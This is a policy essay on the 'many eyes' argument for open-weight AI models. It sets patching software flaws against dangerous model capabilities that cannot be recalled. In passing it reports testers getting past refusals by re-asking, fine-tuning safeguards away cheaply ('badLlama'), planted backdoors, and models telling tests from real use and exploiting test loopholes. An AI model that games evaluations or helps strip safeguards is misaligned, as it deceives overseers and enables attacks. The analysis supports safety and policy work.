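# Dangerous Capabilities and Software Vulnerabilities: When Public Scrutiny of Open AI Models Leads to a Fix

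## What the many-eyes argument claims, and what a released model contains

Anyone may read, change and share the source code of open-source software. Its supporters often say this makes it safer, because the more people examine a program, the more flaws they find, and programmers can then fix them. This is the many-eyes argument. People have since applied it to open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta publishes the Llama models, has argued from the history of open-source software that such models may be safer than those companies keep private. How well the argument applies to models depends largely on what people find when they examine them.

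A volunteer reading the code of a widely used web browser might notice that it copies text from a web page into a block of memory without checking that the text fits. An attacker could write a page with too much text to overwrite the adjacent memory and, with some skill, make a visitor's computer run the attacker's commands. If the volunteer reports the flaw, the browser's maker can add a length check and release a new version, and the attack will no longer work against anyone who installs it.

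Now take GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran the official release through 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model completed three of them at least once each, working its way from one compromised application to internal services and across several machines, and writing and repairing its own scripts as it went. It refused nothing. Irregular had not seen a stronger result from an open-weight model. (Closed models, which people can use only through their developers, are still ahead: on an index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 scores where the best of them stood six or seven months earlier, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on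 cyber*.)

In both cases an outsider examined something that anyone can download and learned something alarming about it. The many-eyes argument developed from cases like the browser.

### Linus's Law and the steps it depends on

The slogan comes from *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997), in which the programmer Eric Raymond tried to explain why Linux worked. Several thousand people, many of them part-timers, were writing the operating system together over the internet. Raymond had believed that anything so complex needed a small group working in isolation and releasing new versions rarely. But Linus Torvalds, who ran the project, sometimes released more than one version a day early on.

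In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond claimed that, given enough testers and co-developers, someone will soon pin down almost any problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. He called this Linus's Law, and it is better known in his shorter version, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

The many-eyes argument is that each user stresses a program in a slightly different way and brings different tools to the problem, so a larger crowd is more likely to include someone who finds a given bug easy, even if it still baffles the person who wrote the code. The people hunting for bugs also have little need to coordinate with one another, so a project can add hundreds of them without spending much more time in meetings. Raymond accepted Torvalds's correction that the person who finds a problem is often not the person who understands it, and that finding it is the harder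 part.

Raymond's evidence was thin, though. He argued that if the law were false, a system as complex as Linux, with so many contributors, should at some point have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. But Linux might have held up because Torvalds had good judgement about which changes to accept, or because, as Raymond himself pointed out, the people who contribute to such a project are unusually able. Raymond was also writing about bugs in general, most of which bother the person running the program, who therefore wants the fixed version.

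Security asks for more than the slogan mentions. For the volunteer's discovery to protect people who use the browser, all of this has to happen:

1. Someone looks at the program, by reading its code or by feeding it strange input.
2. They find the flaw.
3. They report it to people who will repair it, and don't sell it to people who would exploit it.
4. Someone writes a fix, called a patch.
5. The maker distributes the patch.
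6. Operators install it. An operator is the person or organisation that runs a given copy of a program.
7. The attack stops working.

Linus's Law covers looking, finding and fixing, and Torvalds's constant releases took care of distribution. Installation took little effort in Raymond's setting because his users were enthusiasts who wanted the newest version (cautious ones could stay with a version marked stable). *open wide*, a popular article on the mathematics of debugging, describes a model that leaves this step out. Users spot bugs with one probability and programmers fix them with another. Open-source development does better than closed development in this model, but the model assumes that open-source users are always running a version with all the latest fixes. Real operators take longer to install fixes. A software developer argues in the blog post *a year to fix security* that installation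 is now the hard part, since critical systems often need someone on site or a carefully staged rollout to avoid downtime.

The last step stops the attack on the browser because the victim's copy no longer has the flaw that the attack needed. The malicious page still exists, and the attacker still has the skill that went into it.

### What is in the file

An open-weight model reaches its users as a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns a prompt into a response. The developer passes enormous amounts of text through the model, and an automatic procedure, rather than a person, adjusts the weights until the output improves. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that a developer might publish: the weights, the training data, and the "pipeline", meaning the code and documentation behind the training. Some projects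 publish all three, but Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Mistral Large 3 come with only their weights.

Programmers write source code so that other people can read it, and a reviewer can usually connect a line of code to what the program does. Zingg and colleagues point out that a model's weights have no such clear link to its behaviour. Researchers have tools for probing the weights, but for most purposes, examining a model means running it and observing its output.

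The volunteer with the browser can point to the faulty line. Someone who finds that a model overuses the word "delve" (an example from Nobel and colleagues) can suspect that the training text was full of a kind of English that favours the word, but an outsider without the training data can only guess. In Torvalds's terms, finding a problem in a model leaves people further from understanding it than finding a bug in source code does.

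Findings about a model's abilities depend on the test. In 2026 the British and American government institutes for AI security tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, on 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did much worse than the leading American models. In a test on simulated company networks by the evaluation company Vals, an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73 per cent of the objectives, against about 81 per cent for an OpenAI model available only to approved customers, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a report in WIRED. The models and the tasks differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but either one alone would give a reader the wrong idea of how far open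 models lag.

Tests can also overstate a model's ability. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, the model's memory of the original code contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so some of its apparent skill at finding flaws may have been recall.

### Capabilities, safeguards and the missing developer

A capability is something a model can do. A dangerous capability is one that would help a person cause serious harm, such as by attacking computer systems or making a pathogen. A safeguard is anything meant to stop people from using the model for harm. People can easily confuse capabilities with safeguards. When a chatbot refuses to help with a break-in, for example, the user learns about its safeguards but little about whether it could have helped.

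The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, offers a clean illustration. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two closed OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, as described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI ran them with their cyber safeguards switched off, and warns that the results don't reflect what the models would do for the public with the safeguards on. The ability to break into Zero Energy belongs to the model either way. (The network had no human defenders watching it, so the result is weaker evidence about well-guarded companies.)

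Some safeguards are part of a model's weights. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the effects of this training are included in the file. Developers apply other safeguards on their own computers, by monitoring requests, filtering traffic with classifiers, and banning users who misbehave. These work for a closed model because every request passes through machines the developer controls. The developer also runs every copy of the model, so it can change or withdraw the model overnight.

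The operator of a downloaded model needs only the file, freely available software to run it, and enough computing power, and the model runs without contacting the developer. This independence is much of the appeal. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI acknowledges that people can run open-weight models without sending data to anyone, adapt them, and rely on them not to change. But a developer who has released the weights can no longer monitor use, cut off a user or recall a copy, and AISI describes this loss of control as permanent. People who want to use the model to attack others can download and run it too.

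Running the model needn't cost much. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network cost about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with the closed Claude models it tested. AISI didn't use the developers' own services for the open models, so real costs may differ. DeepSeek's model also performed worse on that network.

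A model's trained refusals are released with its weights, but they did little to block requests in these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, and the testers got past this by asking again. Kimi K3 helped with exploit writing and offensive operations without refusing.

Operators can also change a model, and they can get better at using it. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small amount of data, which shifts its weights a little and changes its behaviour. In an example from Nobel and colleagues, an engineer could fine-tune a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics to get one that writes in his style. Modifying Llama's weights has also produced "badLlama", a version without Meta's built-in safeguards.

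Elicitation means finding out what a model can do when someone prompts, equips or fine-tunes it well. A tester who supplies hacking tools, a large budget and many attempts can find much stronger capabilities in the same weights than one who asks once. AISI made no special effort to elicit the capabilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and thinks its scores for them are probably slightly low as a result.

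### Why a developer may not know what it has released

The developers of a browser know which features it has because someone had to write each one. A model's abilities come from training on a vast range of material, and a developer who wants a good programming assistant may also get a model that is good at breaking into computer systems, since the two skills draw on much of the same knowledge. The developer learns what the model can do by testing it, and can miss abilities that the tests don't cover.

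A developer's tests before release may miss dangerous capabilities. In Zero Energy, models behaved in ways that AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks: they formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. A developer who had stopped at the easier networks would not have seen this. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that, in AISI's view, better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could each have improved the results further. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reports that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

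A developer can know about a model's dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Z.ai knew before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 that the model was good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai said so and held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. The released model still refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios.

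Testing also continues after release. A downloaded copy's weights stay the same unless users fine-tune them for their own purposes, but users also find better prompts and attach better tools. An ability that nobody had noticed at release can be discovered months later, when thousands of people already have the model.

People examining an open-weight model may find very different things. One person finds a prompt that gets past the model's refusals. Another finds a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone planted by slipping documents into the training data. Someone else notices that the model uses a certain word oddly often, and Irregular finds that the model can break into networks. For each finding, which steps between examining the model and making the attack fail can be completed, and which can't?

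## The case that public scrutiny makes open-weight models safer

The argument that openness makes AI models safer is older than models that can break into networks. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs, but at first withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news. It released the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term "responsible disclosure" comes from computer security, where someone who finds a software flaw often tells the program's maker before the public, so that the maker has time to write a patch.

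OpenAI's critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) interviewed some of these critics and traced their arguments to older debates about disclosing software flaws, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the lessons apply to AI.

### Grover and the copy of GPT-2

Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, was on the team that released Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, in June 2019. The team built it to learn what a propagandist could do with such a model and how to defend against it.

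Zellers defended the release in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He thought Grover could do little damage yet, because readers and software could often recognise a long machine-written article, and a propagandist would still need a lot of human labour to keep the articles on message. Training the largest version had cost only $35,000, so a serious adversary could afford a bigger one. Researchers needed the weights, he argued, because people who defend computer systems rely partly on studying the attacks an adversary might use.

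Withholding the Grover generator would also have meant withholding one of the best detectors of generated articles. With some fine-tuning, Grover could distinguish its own articles from human ones with 92 to 97 per cent accuracy, depending on the assumptions about the adversary. It also recognised GPT-2's articles with 96 per cent accuracy without any training on them.

This is a good argument, but the detector doesn't fix Grover. It could protect a website's readers, but Grover could still generate fake news as well as before. The argument also depends on the machine-written articles of 2019 being fairly easy to recognise, and Zellers expected the real danger to come from bigger models.

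He also did not favour publishing everything at once. His team published the weights of the smaller models, but at first gave the largest only to vetted research teams that applied, more than 30 of them. He said that OpenAI's staged release had partly inspired this approach. He rejected one compromise, in which researchers could query a model without seeing its weights, because he thought it would either fail to prevent misuse or get in the way of research. He disliked having made up the rules alone, and wanted the field to agree on norms that would discourage people from releasing attacks before defences against them existed.

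Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that models like GPT-2 weren't dangerous. When his own team published a language model, he accepted that such models were dangerous but said this was a reason for more openness, since researchers needed access to the tools to guard against malicious uses. It's a little convenient that he reached the same conclusion from opposite premises, but the second argument still has to be judged on whether access leads to a defence that works.

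Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, set out to show that withholding GPT-2 was pointless. They rebuilt the version that OpenAI was still holding back, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. The students had no experience in language modelling and reused much of Grover's code. They argued that if they could do it, many others could too, and that publishing the copy would at least help people trying to counter machine-written text.

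This demonstration was hard to answer, since OpenAI's delay only made sense if the model was difficult to copy. Gokaslan's complaint about the length of the delay was weaker. He told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a software flaw, whereas OpenAI was waiting several months. But that month gives a programmer time to write a patch, and nobody was writing a patch that would stop GPT-2 from producing fake reviews.

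### Zuckerberg's two arguments

Mark Zuckerberg's July 2024 essay made an argument closer to Linus's Law. In a passage quoted in Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay*, he wrote that open-source AI should be significantly safer because the systems are "more transparent and can be widely scrutinized". He also wrote that Meta, unlike closed developers, doesn't rely on selling access to its models, so releasing Llama didn't undercut its revenue.

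He didn't expect scrutiny to deal with every kind of harm, though. According to Time, he distinguished between unintentional and intentional harm. He expected open models to do better than closed ones on unintentional harm, such as a chatbot giving bad health advice, because more people can notice the problem and fix it. For deliberate misuse, he looked to "large-scale actors" such as companies and governments, whose greater computing power would let them keep smaller offenders in check.

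Zuckerberg applied the many-eyes argument mainly to problems that the model's operator also wants fixed. For attackers, he argued instead that defenders would have more computing power. But attackers may not need much, given how little AISI's simulated break-ins cost with open models.

Meta's enthusiasm for publishing weights has varied since. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that the risks of advanced AI might require the company to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Over the following year, Meta released some models openly and kept others closed. On 10 August 2026, it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to release those of Muse Spark 1.2, which *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes as the company's most advanced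 model on the market.

Zuckerberg published another essay the same day, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. PPC Land counted the phrase "balance of power" 23 times in its 6,542 words. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said that centralisation worried him more than any specific risk that other people were talking about, and that putting the technology "in everybody's hands" was one way to get checks and balances.

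That argument is about who holds power, so it would still apply even if nobody ever found a flaw in a Meta model. It may be right, but it isn't evidence that scrutiny makes models safer. Zuckerberg also said Meta's independent board would be able to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them. Evidently Meta means to catch some problems before the public can examine a model.

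### The letter of July 2026

The most prominent recent statement of the position grew out of a trade dispute. In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the model came close to the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost.

On 22 July the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation, that is, of training K3 on the output of a model belonging to the American company Anthropic. A day later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that the government could impose sanctions or put Moonshot on the Entity List if officials confirmed the theft of intellectual property (Caixin Global, 2026). GZERO Media explains that putting Chinese labs on that list would effectively cut off American access to them without a licence. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected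 the accusation in a press statement, which CSET published in translation as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

On 24 July a group of companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. According to Nvidia's copy, the original 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Caixin Global reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the letter, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding it.

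Google and OpenAI abstained at first but signed over the following weekend. By 28 July the letter had 132 signatories, and by 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270. Anthropic didn't sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights don't necessarily make AI safer or favour defenders.

The long list of signatories is better evidence of opposition to restrictions than of belief in the many-eyes argument. Most of the letter is about cost, competition and customers' control over their own data and technology. Google and OpenAI generally keep their most advanced models closed. Around the time OpenAI signed, its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape", as quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. The letter also wasn't prompted by anyone inspecting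 K3's weights, because Moonshot had promised to release them on 27 July, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported at the launch.

The signatories make their case about safety in two paragraphs. They concede that developers can't control released weights and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse", but argue that attackers are using advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to threats. They say open models allow vulnerabilities to be "discovered and remediated across many teams". They add that a broad community can examine the models, identify their vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, whereas closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They infer from the record of open-source software that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test and strengthen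 the models.

It isn't clear which vulnerabilities the many teams are supposed to remediate. This claim comes straight after a sentence about defending against cyberattacks, so it could mean flaws in ordinary software that defenders find with a model's help and then patch. But the next paragraph is about vulnerabilities in the models themselves. Fixing those would require reaching copies that the developer, by the signatories' own account, no longer controls, and the letter doesn't adequately explain how that would be done.

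### Finding problems and repairing them

The 2019 critics, Zuckerberg and the letter's signatories make several claims that are easy to confuse. The most familiar is that more people will find more problems. This supports the looking and finding steps in the chain that led from the volunteer's discovery to a safe browser. It applies to dangerous capabilities as well as flaws, since an outsider can discover either.

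Nobel and colleagues are sceptical of the wider analogy with open-source software, but they present this part of the case generously. In their account, independent researchers can check an open model for prejudiced answers, safety experts can look for harmful advice, and academics can publish findings that developers of other models can use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that open models let more people find and fix flaws, but also let more people exploit them.

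People can test a closed model by sending it prompts. A tester who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, probe its internal workings and repeat a test months later on the same copy. The developer can't cut off the tester's access. This matters most for elicitation, because a tester who can remove the refusals learns more about what the model could do for a determined attacker.

It is less certain how many people will look. Raymond's volunteers could run Linux on their own computers, but few volunteers have a machine that could run Kimi K3. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the file would take up 2.8 terabytes even at one byte each. Other organisations can host the model online, but their users lose some of the access that made the weights valuable. CSET also warns that many people may lack the computing power to experiment with open models rigorously. More people will examine a model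 that runs on a laptop, such as Muse Glimmer, but it is probably also less dangerous than Kimi K3.

A related claim is that outsiders may never learn of a flaw or a dangerous capability in a closed model if the company's own testers miss it or keep quiet. Nobel and colleagues similarly complain that fewer people test a closed model, that the company often keeps the testers' findings to itself, and that everyone else has to take the company's word.

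That's a weakness of closed models, but publishing the weights isn't the only remedy. AISI ran its Zero Energy test on closed models with their safeguards off. But AISI is a government institute. A doctoral student in Zellers's position would have much more trouble getting that kind of access, and may be the person who thinks of the test that everyone else missed. On the other hand, closed models are easier to fix once the developer learns of a problem, because it can change the model for all its users at once.

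Supporters also say that outsiders can repair or adapt an open model themselves. They can write the fix and help distribute it by publishing the improved version. Suppose a delivery company uses Llama to answer customers and finds that it replies rudely to people who write in broken English. The company can fine-tune its copy without waiting for Meta and offer the result to others. With a closed model, it might have to wait for the developer or do without a fix.

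For flaws of this sort I would expect the many-eyes argument to hold up fairly well, with two limits.

 

Outsiders can't easily contribute a repair to the original version of an open-weight model. Intel and AMD regularly send changes to the main Linux project, and everyone who uses Linux benefits. Nobel and colleagues argue that open-weight models have no equivalent, because a contributor can't predict how changing the weights will affect the rest of the model's behaviour without understanding the training data and experimenting with it. Each team ends up repairing its own copy and has to redo the work when the developer releases a new version.

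A repair also helps only the people who adopt it. The delivery company wants its chatbot to be polite, so it has a reason to install a fix. Someone who downloaded a model to break into networks doesn't want a version that is worse at it, and can fine-tune the model to be better at it. Nobel and colleagues put the cost of removing safety guardrails at under $200. Repair can therefore help with flaws and with safeguards that the operator wants to keep, but it does little about a capability that the operator wants to use.

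### Claims that don't depend on scrutiny

The letter's signatories say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', so they count a model's capabilities as a benefit. This benefit doesn't depend on anyone finding a fault in the model. A security team uses the model to search its own systems for flaws, much as testers use published hacking tools, and each flaw it finds then goes through the ordinary software patching process. Zellers's detector was an early example of using a model's capabilities for defense.

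Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, otherwise a scathing critic of Zuckerberg, agrees with him here. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports Lane's view that shared access to open-source AI is important for protection when AI can be used to hack voting systems and the infrastructure that pays out benefits. A small public agency may not be an approved customer for a closed company's best hacking model, and may not be allowed to send its data outside, so an open model would be better than nothing. But this is an argument for giving defenders access, so it supports open weights only to the extent that defenders can't get good enough access another way.

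The last claim is that attackers will get the capability anyway. It doesn't support any step in the chain, but it implies that a failure in the chain would do little harm, because withholding the model wouldn't have kept the capability from attackers for long. The evidence for this was strong in 2019, when Grover cost $35,000 to train and two students copied GPT-2 for about $50,000.

Kimi K3 has nearly 1,900 times as many parameters as the model the two students copied. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to the cost of training, but two students are not going to rebuild K3. An attacker without a large company's resources has to steal such a model, pay for access to it or wait for somebody to publish one. The claim is therefore now a prediction about other developers. Zuckerberg frames it as a matter of national competition, warning that slowing American releases by even a month could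 let foreign models race ahead.

K3 makes that prediction plausible because it shows that a Chinese company will publish a model close to the American frontier regardless of what the US government wants. The prediction is most convincing when a comparable model is already available for download. It is much less help to a developer deciding whether to release the first open model with a given capability.

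## The case that a dangerous capability is not a flaw anyone can patch

A developer deciding whether to publish the first open model with some dangerous capability could worry less if someone could deal with the capability afterwards, as the browser's maker dealt with the missing length check. Critics of open release think nobody can. They mostly accept that outsiders will find problems, but they doubt that finding a dangerous capability leads to the kind of repair that makes finding a software flaw worthwhile.

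Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, put the core of the reasoning in a few sentences. Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. A flaw in a program mostly endangers the people who run the program.
2. They therefore want the patch, and each of them who installs it is safer.
3. A dangerous capability in a model mostly endangers people who don't run the model.
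4. The operators to worry about are the ones who mean to do harm, and they have no reason to install a version that is worse at it.
5. Nobody can make them install it, because their copies run without the developer.

If all of this is true, those operators can still use the capability after someone finds it and publishes a version of the model without it.

Software flaws sometimes endanger bystanders. A hospital with an unpatched records system puts its patients' privacy at risk, and a hijacked home router can send junk traffic to strangers without its owner noticing. Zingg and colleagues, who make the same argument about who gets hurt, count a service provider's customers among the people a flaw can affect. But neither the hospital nor the router's owner objects to the patch. The maker can show them intrusive warnings, or write the program so that it won't run until they update. These measures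 don't work on someone who wants to keep what the patch would remove.

People who want a patch may still not install it. Seger and colleagues point out that even with ordinary open-source software, people who build on it fail to install updates more often than not. Some don't know their version is out of date, and others find that the new one doesn't work with the rest of their systems. So the second step is a claim about what is in people's interest, and the patch may still take years to reach them.

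Even harmless users can have a reason to oppose a safety update to a model. Such an update often stops the model from doing something it used to do, whereas a browser patch removes nothing the user would miss. Seger and colleagues give the example of people who make nude art with an image generator and would rather keep the old version. These people may also prefer not to report the problem that would prompt an update, in which case the process fails before anyone has tried to write a fix.

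A developer can't make people update copies of its model that they run themselves, and it probably doesn't know which operators are hostile. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) points out that hostile operators can switch off the watermarks that mark a model's output as machine-made, which makes it hard to trace an attack to a particular model.

### Ten thousand copies

If 10,000 organisations run a program with a flaw in it and 95 per cent of them install the patch, an attacker who knows about the flaw can use it against 500 organisations instead of 10,000. Each further percentage point of uptake protects another 100, so uptake is a good measure of what the discovery achieved.

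Suppose that 10,000 people have downloaded a model that can break into networks, and five of them intend to use it for that. The developer publishes a replacement without the ability, and everyone but those five switches to it. An uptake of 99.95 per cent would be excellent for a software patch, but here the danger is unchanged because the five people who intend to break into networks still have the original model.

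The result depends on who declines. If the five hostile operators had the same 95 per cent chance of switching as everyone else, we would expect 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 hostile copies to remain, and the replacement would have worked as well as the patch did. More generally, if a share *q* of *k* hostile operators switch, *k*(1 − *q*) hostile copies remain, regardless of how many other people switch. The critics are in effect claiming that *q* is close to zero.

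An attacker can use the software flaw against only the 500 exposed organisations, which limits the damage. The damage from five hostile copies of a model has no such limit, because their owners can duplicate them and use them against any number of targets. Seger and colleagues observe that even a few requests to a model might be enough in some domains, for instance if an attacker needs only one critical vulnerability to disrupt a piece of infrastructure.

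The example is a little unfair to the developer because it ignores people who try to download the model after the update. A sixth attacker who arrives next month may find only the replacement. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, accept that a model becomes much less accessible when its distributors stop serving it, although nothing reliably stops people from using and sharing the copies they already have. Withdrawal therefore helps, particularly against attackers who are lazy or late. How much it helps depends on how many copies are already in circulation, and those copies were made by the same people who are supposed to scrutinise the model.

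Some of the five may not be dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. That is a reason to think *k* is small, but it was small before anyone had examined the model, so scrutiny didn't make it small.

### When publishing helps the defenders more

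Attackers and defenders both learn from published information, but it may help one group more than the other. Scholars of international relations call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offense-defense balance. Shevlane and Dafoe extended the concept to pieces of knowledge and listed factors that tip the balance.

On the attackers' side they ask whether the attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, which they call counterfactual possession. Attackers might have discovered it themselves or learned it from one another. They also ask whether attackers can absorb and apply what they read. That depends on whether they would notice and understand the publication, how much work it leaves for them to do, and whether they can turn defensive knowledge around, as when the design of a detector shows how to avoid detection. (Publication therefore matters most to people who could use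 the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it, who are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".)

The list for defenders is longer:

- Would they have known anyway? Sounding the alarm adds little when a technology has one obvious misuse, and a great deal when there are many hidden ones.
- Can they absorb and apply the knowledge?
- How many more people will work on a solution because of the publication?
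- Does an effective solution exist? A superficial change may remove the weakness, or it may be built into the fundamentals of the system. The attack may be easy or hard to detect, and it may be so powerful that it overwhelms any defence.
- How hard is it to spread the solution? The maker of a website can impose one centrally, while other solutions need action from a large number of people, some of whom will find it costly.

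Linus's Law covers only one of these factors, the number of people working on the problem. The others were easy to overlook in software because software does well on them. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the vulnerability completely, and automatic updates deliver it to many users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own, so publication helps them less than it seems to. Shevlane and Dafoe think this makes a reasonable case for disclosing software flaws, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a patch.

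Publishing other kinds of knowledge helps defenders much less. In 2003 a computer security researcher, Matt Blaze, published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. By his own account, there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Someone would have had to change the locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He was following the custom in computer security, where publication usually leads to a patch, but it usually doesn't in locksmithing. Nuclear engineering is a starker case, since the blueprint of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone protect people from a bomb.

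Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to be more like the locks than the software. One of their three reasons was that AI imitates things people do, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social life. In 2019, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the way people recognise each other by voice, which no one can patch or would much want to change.

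They also did not think that detecting AI output would make up for this. The Grover team found that if a propagandist used the detector to discard the articles it caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the team also trained the detector on many of those. Catching the fake chief executive might have required software that monitored everyone's calls.

The remaining reason is counterfactual possession, or whether each side would have had the knowledge without publication, which they thought would favour attackers. A hostile state may have researchers who could reproduce a published result, but most wrongdoers don't. The defenders are often companies like Facebook that employ many AI researchers and could well have had the same insight. Publication would then give more to the attackers, who had less to start with.

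Their examples were fake text and fake voices, and they rated digital systems as the easiest kind to patch at scale. The argument from social life is therefore much weaker for GLM-5.3, which can break into networks, than for a model that writes scam messages, because defenders can repair the software it attacks if they get to it in time. The argument from counterfactual possession has become stronger, because few people could now build such a model.

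They also recommend that groups deciding whether to publish set aside the argument that attackers will get the capability anyway because another group will soon publish it. Groups should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is reasonable, because if every group publishes on the grounds that another soon will, the prediction comes true. But the rule suits a community whose members can influence one another, and an American company that withholds a model has very little influence on Moonshot. The company can't bring about the field-wide policy that the rule asks it to consider, so its own decision may change less than the rule implies.

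In an analysis they called preliminary, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication in AI would make security worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. They left out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a bad score on their factors doesn't by itself show that someone should not have published.

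### From research papers to whole models

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mostly about publishing research. Seger and colleagues applied Shevlane and Dafoe's factors to publishing highly capable models, where they expected the balance to lean further towards attackers. They argued, in part, that fixes for models are rarely complete. Nobody understands the inside of an advanced model well enough to be sure where a fault comes from. A model's output involves chance, so a bad answer that disappeared in testing may come back. Models also have trouble distinguishing legitimate instructions from ones an attacker has planted in a document.

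The conclusion that openness favours attackers "remains tentative", they wrote, because it depends on many factors, will vary with the model, its use and the combination of components the developer releases, and may change if better defences arrive. They still held that opening AI favours attackers more than opening software does. They were writing in 2023 about the models they expected next, because they thought the models of the day arguably did not pose the most extreme risks.

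In discussing outside testing, they say a developer can handle discrete bugs, such as an interface glitch or a login fault, fairly well with its own staff and a reporting system. But they concede that a large and varied crowd will be important for finding unintended abilities that the developer's own tests miss, and that its members will need to fine-tune the model. Supporters of openness could make more of this concession.

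So public scrutiny is best at finding dangerous capabilities, which no one can patch. If both points are right, it makes sense for outsiders to examine a model before its weights are public. Seger and colleagues accordingly suggest releasing a model in stages through the developer's own service, or letting vetted researchers download it. As a rule of thumb, they treat a developer's need to keep adding safeguards between stages to prevent harm as a strong sign that publishing the weights would lead to misuse, because users could remove the safeguards.

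These substitutes have a mixed record. OpenAI offered $20,000 in credits for reports of safety problems in ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, but said the submissions revealed little that its own testers hadn't already noticed. The testers may have been thorough, or outsiders who could only type prompts may have missed abilities that fine-tuning would have revealed. The trial doesn't show which explanation is right.

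### Publishing everything

Supporters of openness could reply that the problem is partial openness. When a developer releases only the weights, the public gets a file that no one can read, and it might do better with the training data and code too. Zingg and colleagues considered a model whose developer has published everything and still found four differences from open-source software.

First, outsiders can't reproduce the model. A careful user of open-source software can rebuild a program from its source code and check that the result matches the published version bit for bit. Someone who retrained a language model on the same data with the same code would almost certainly get different weights, because training involves chance, and very few could afford to try. Researchers have demonstrated a way to verify training on models with about a billion parameters, but it isn't yet practical for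 the largest ones. Users therefore have to take the developer's word that the weights came from the published data and code.

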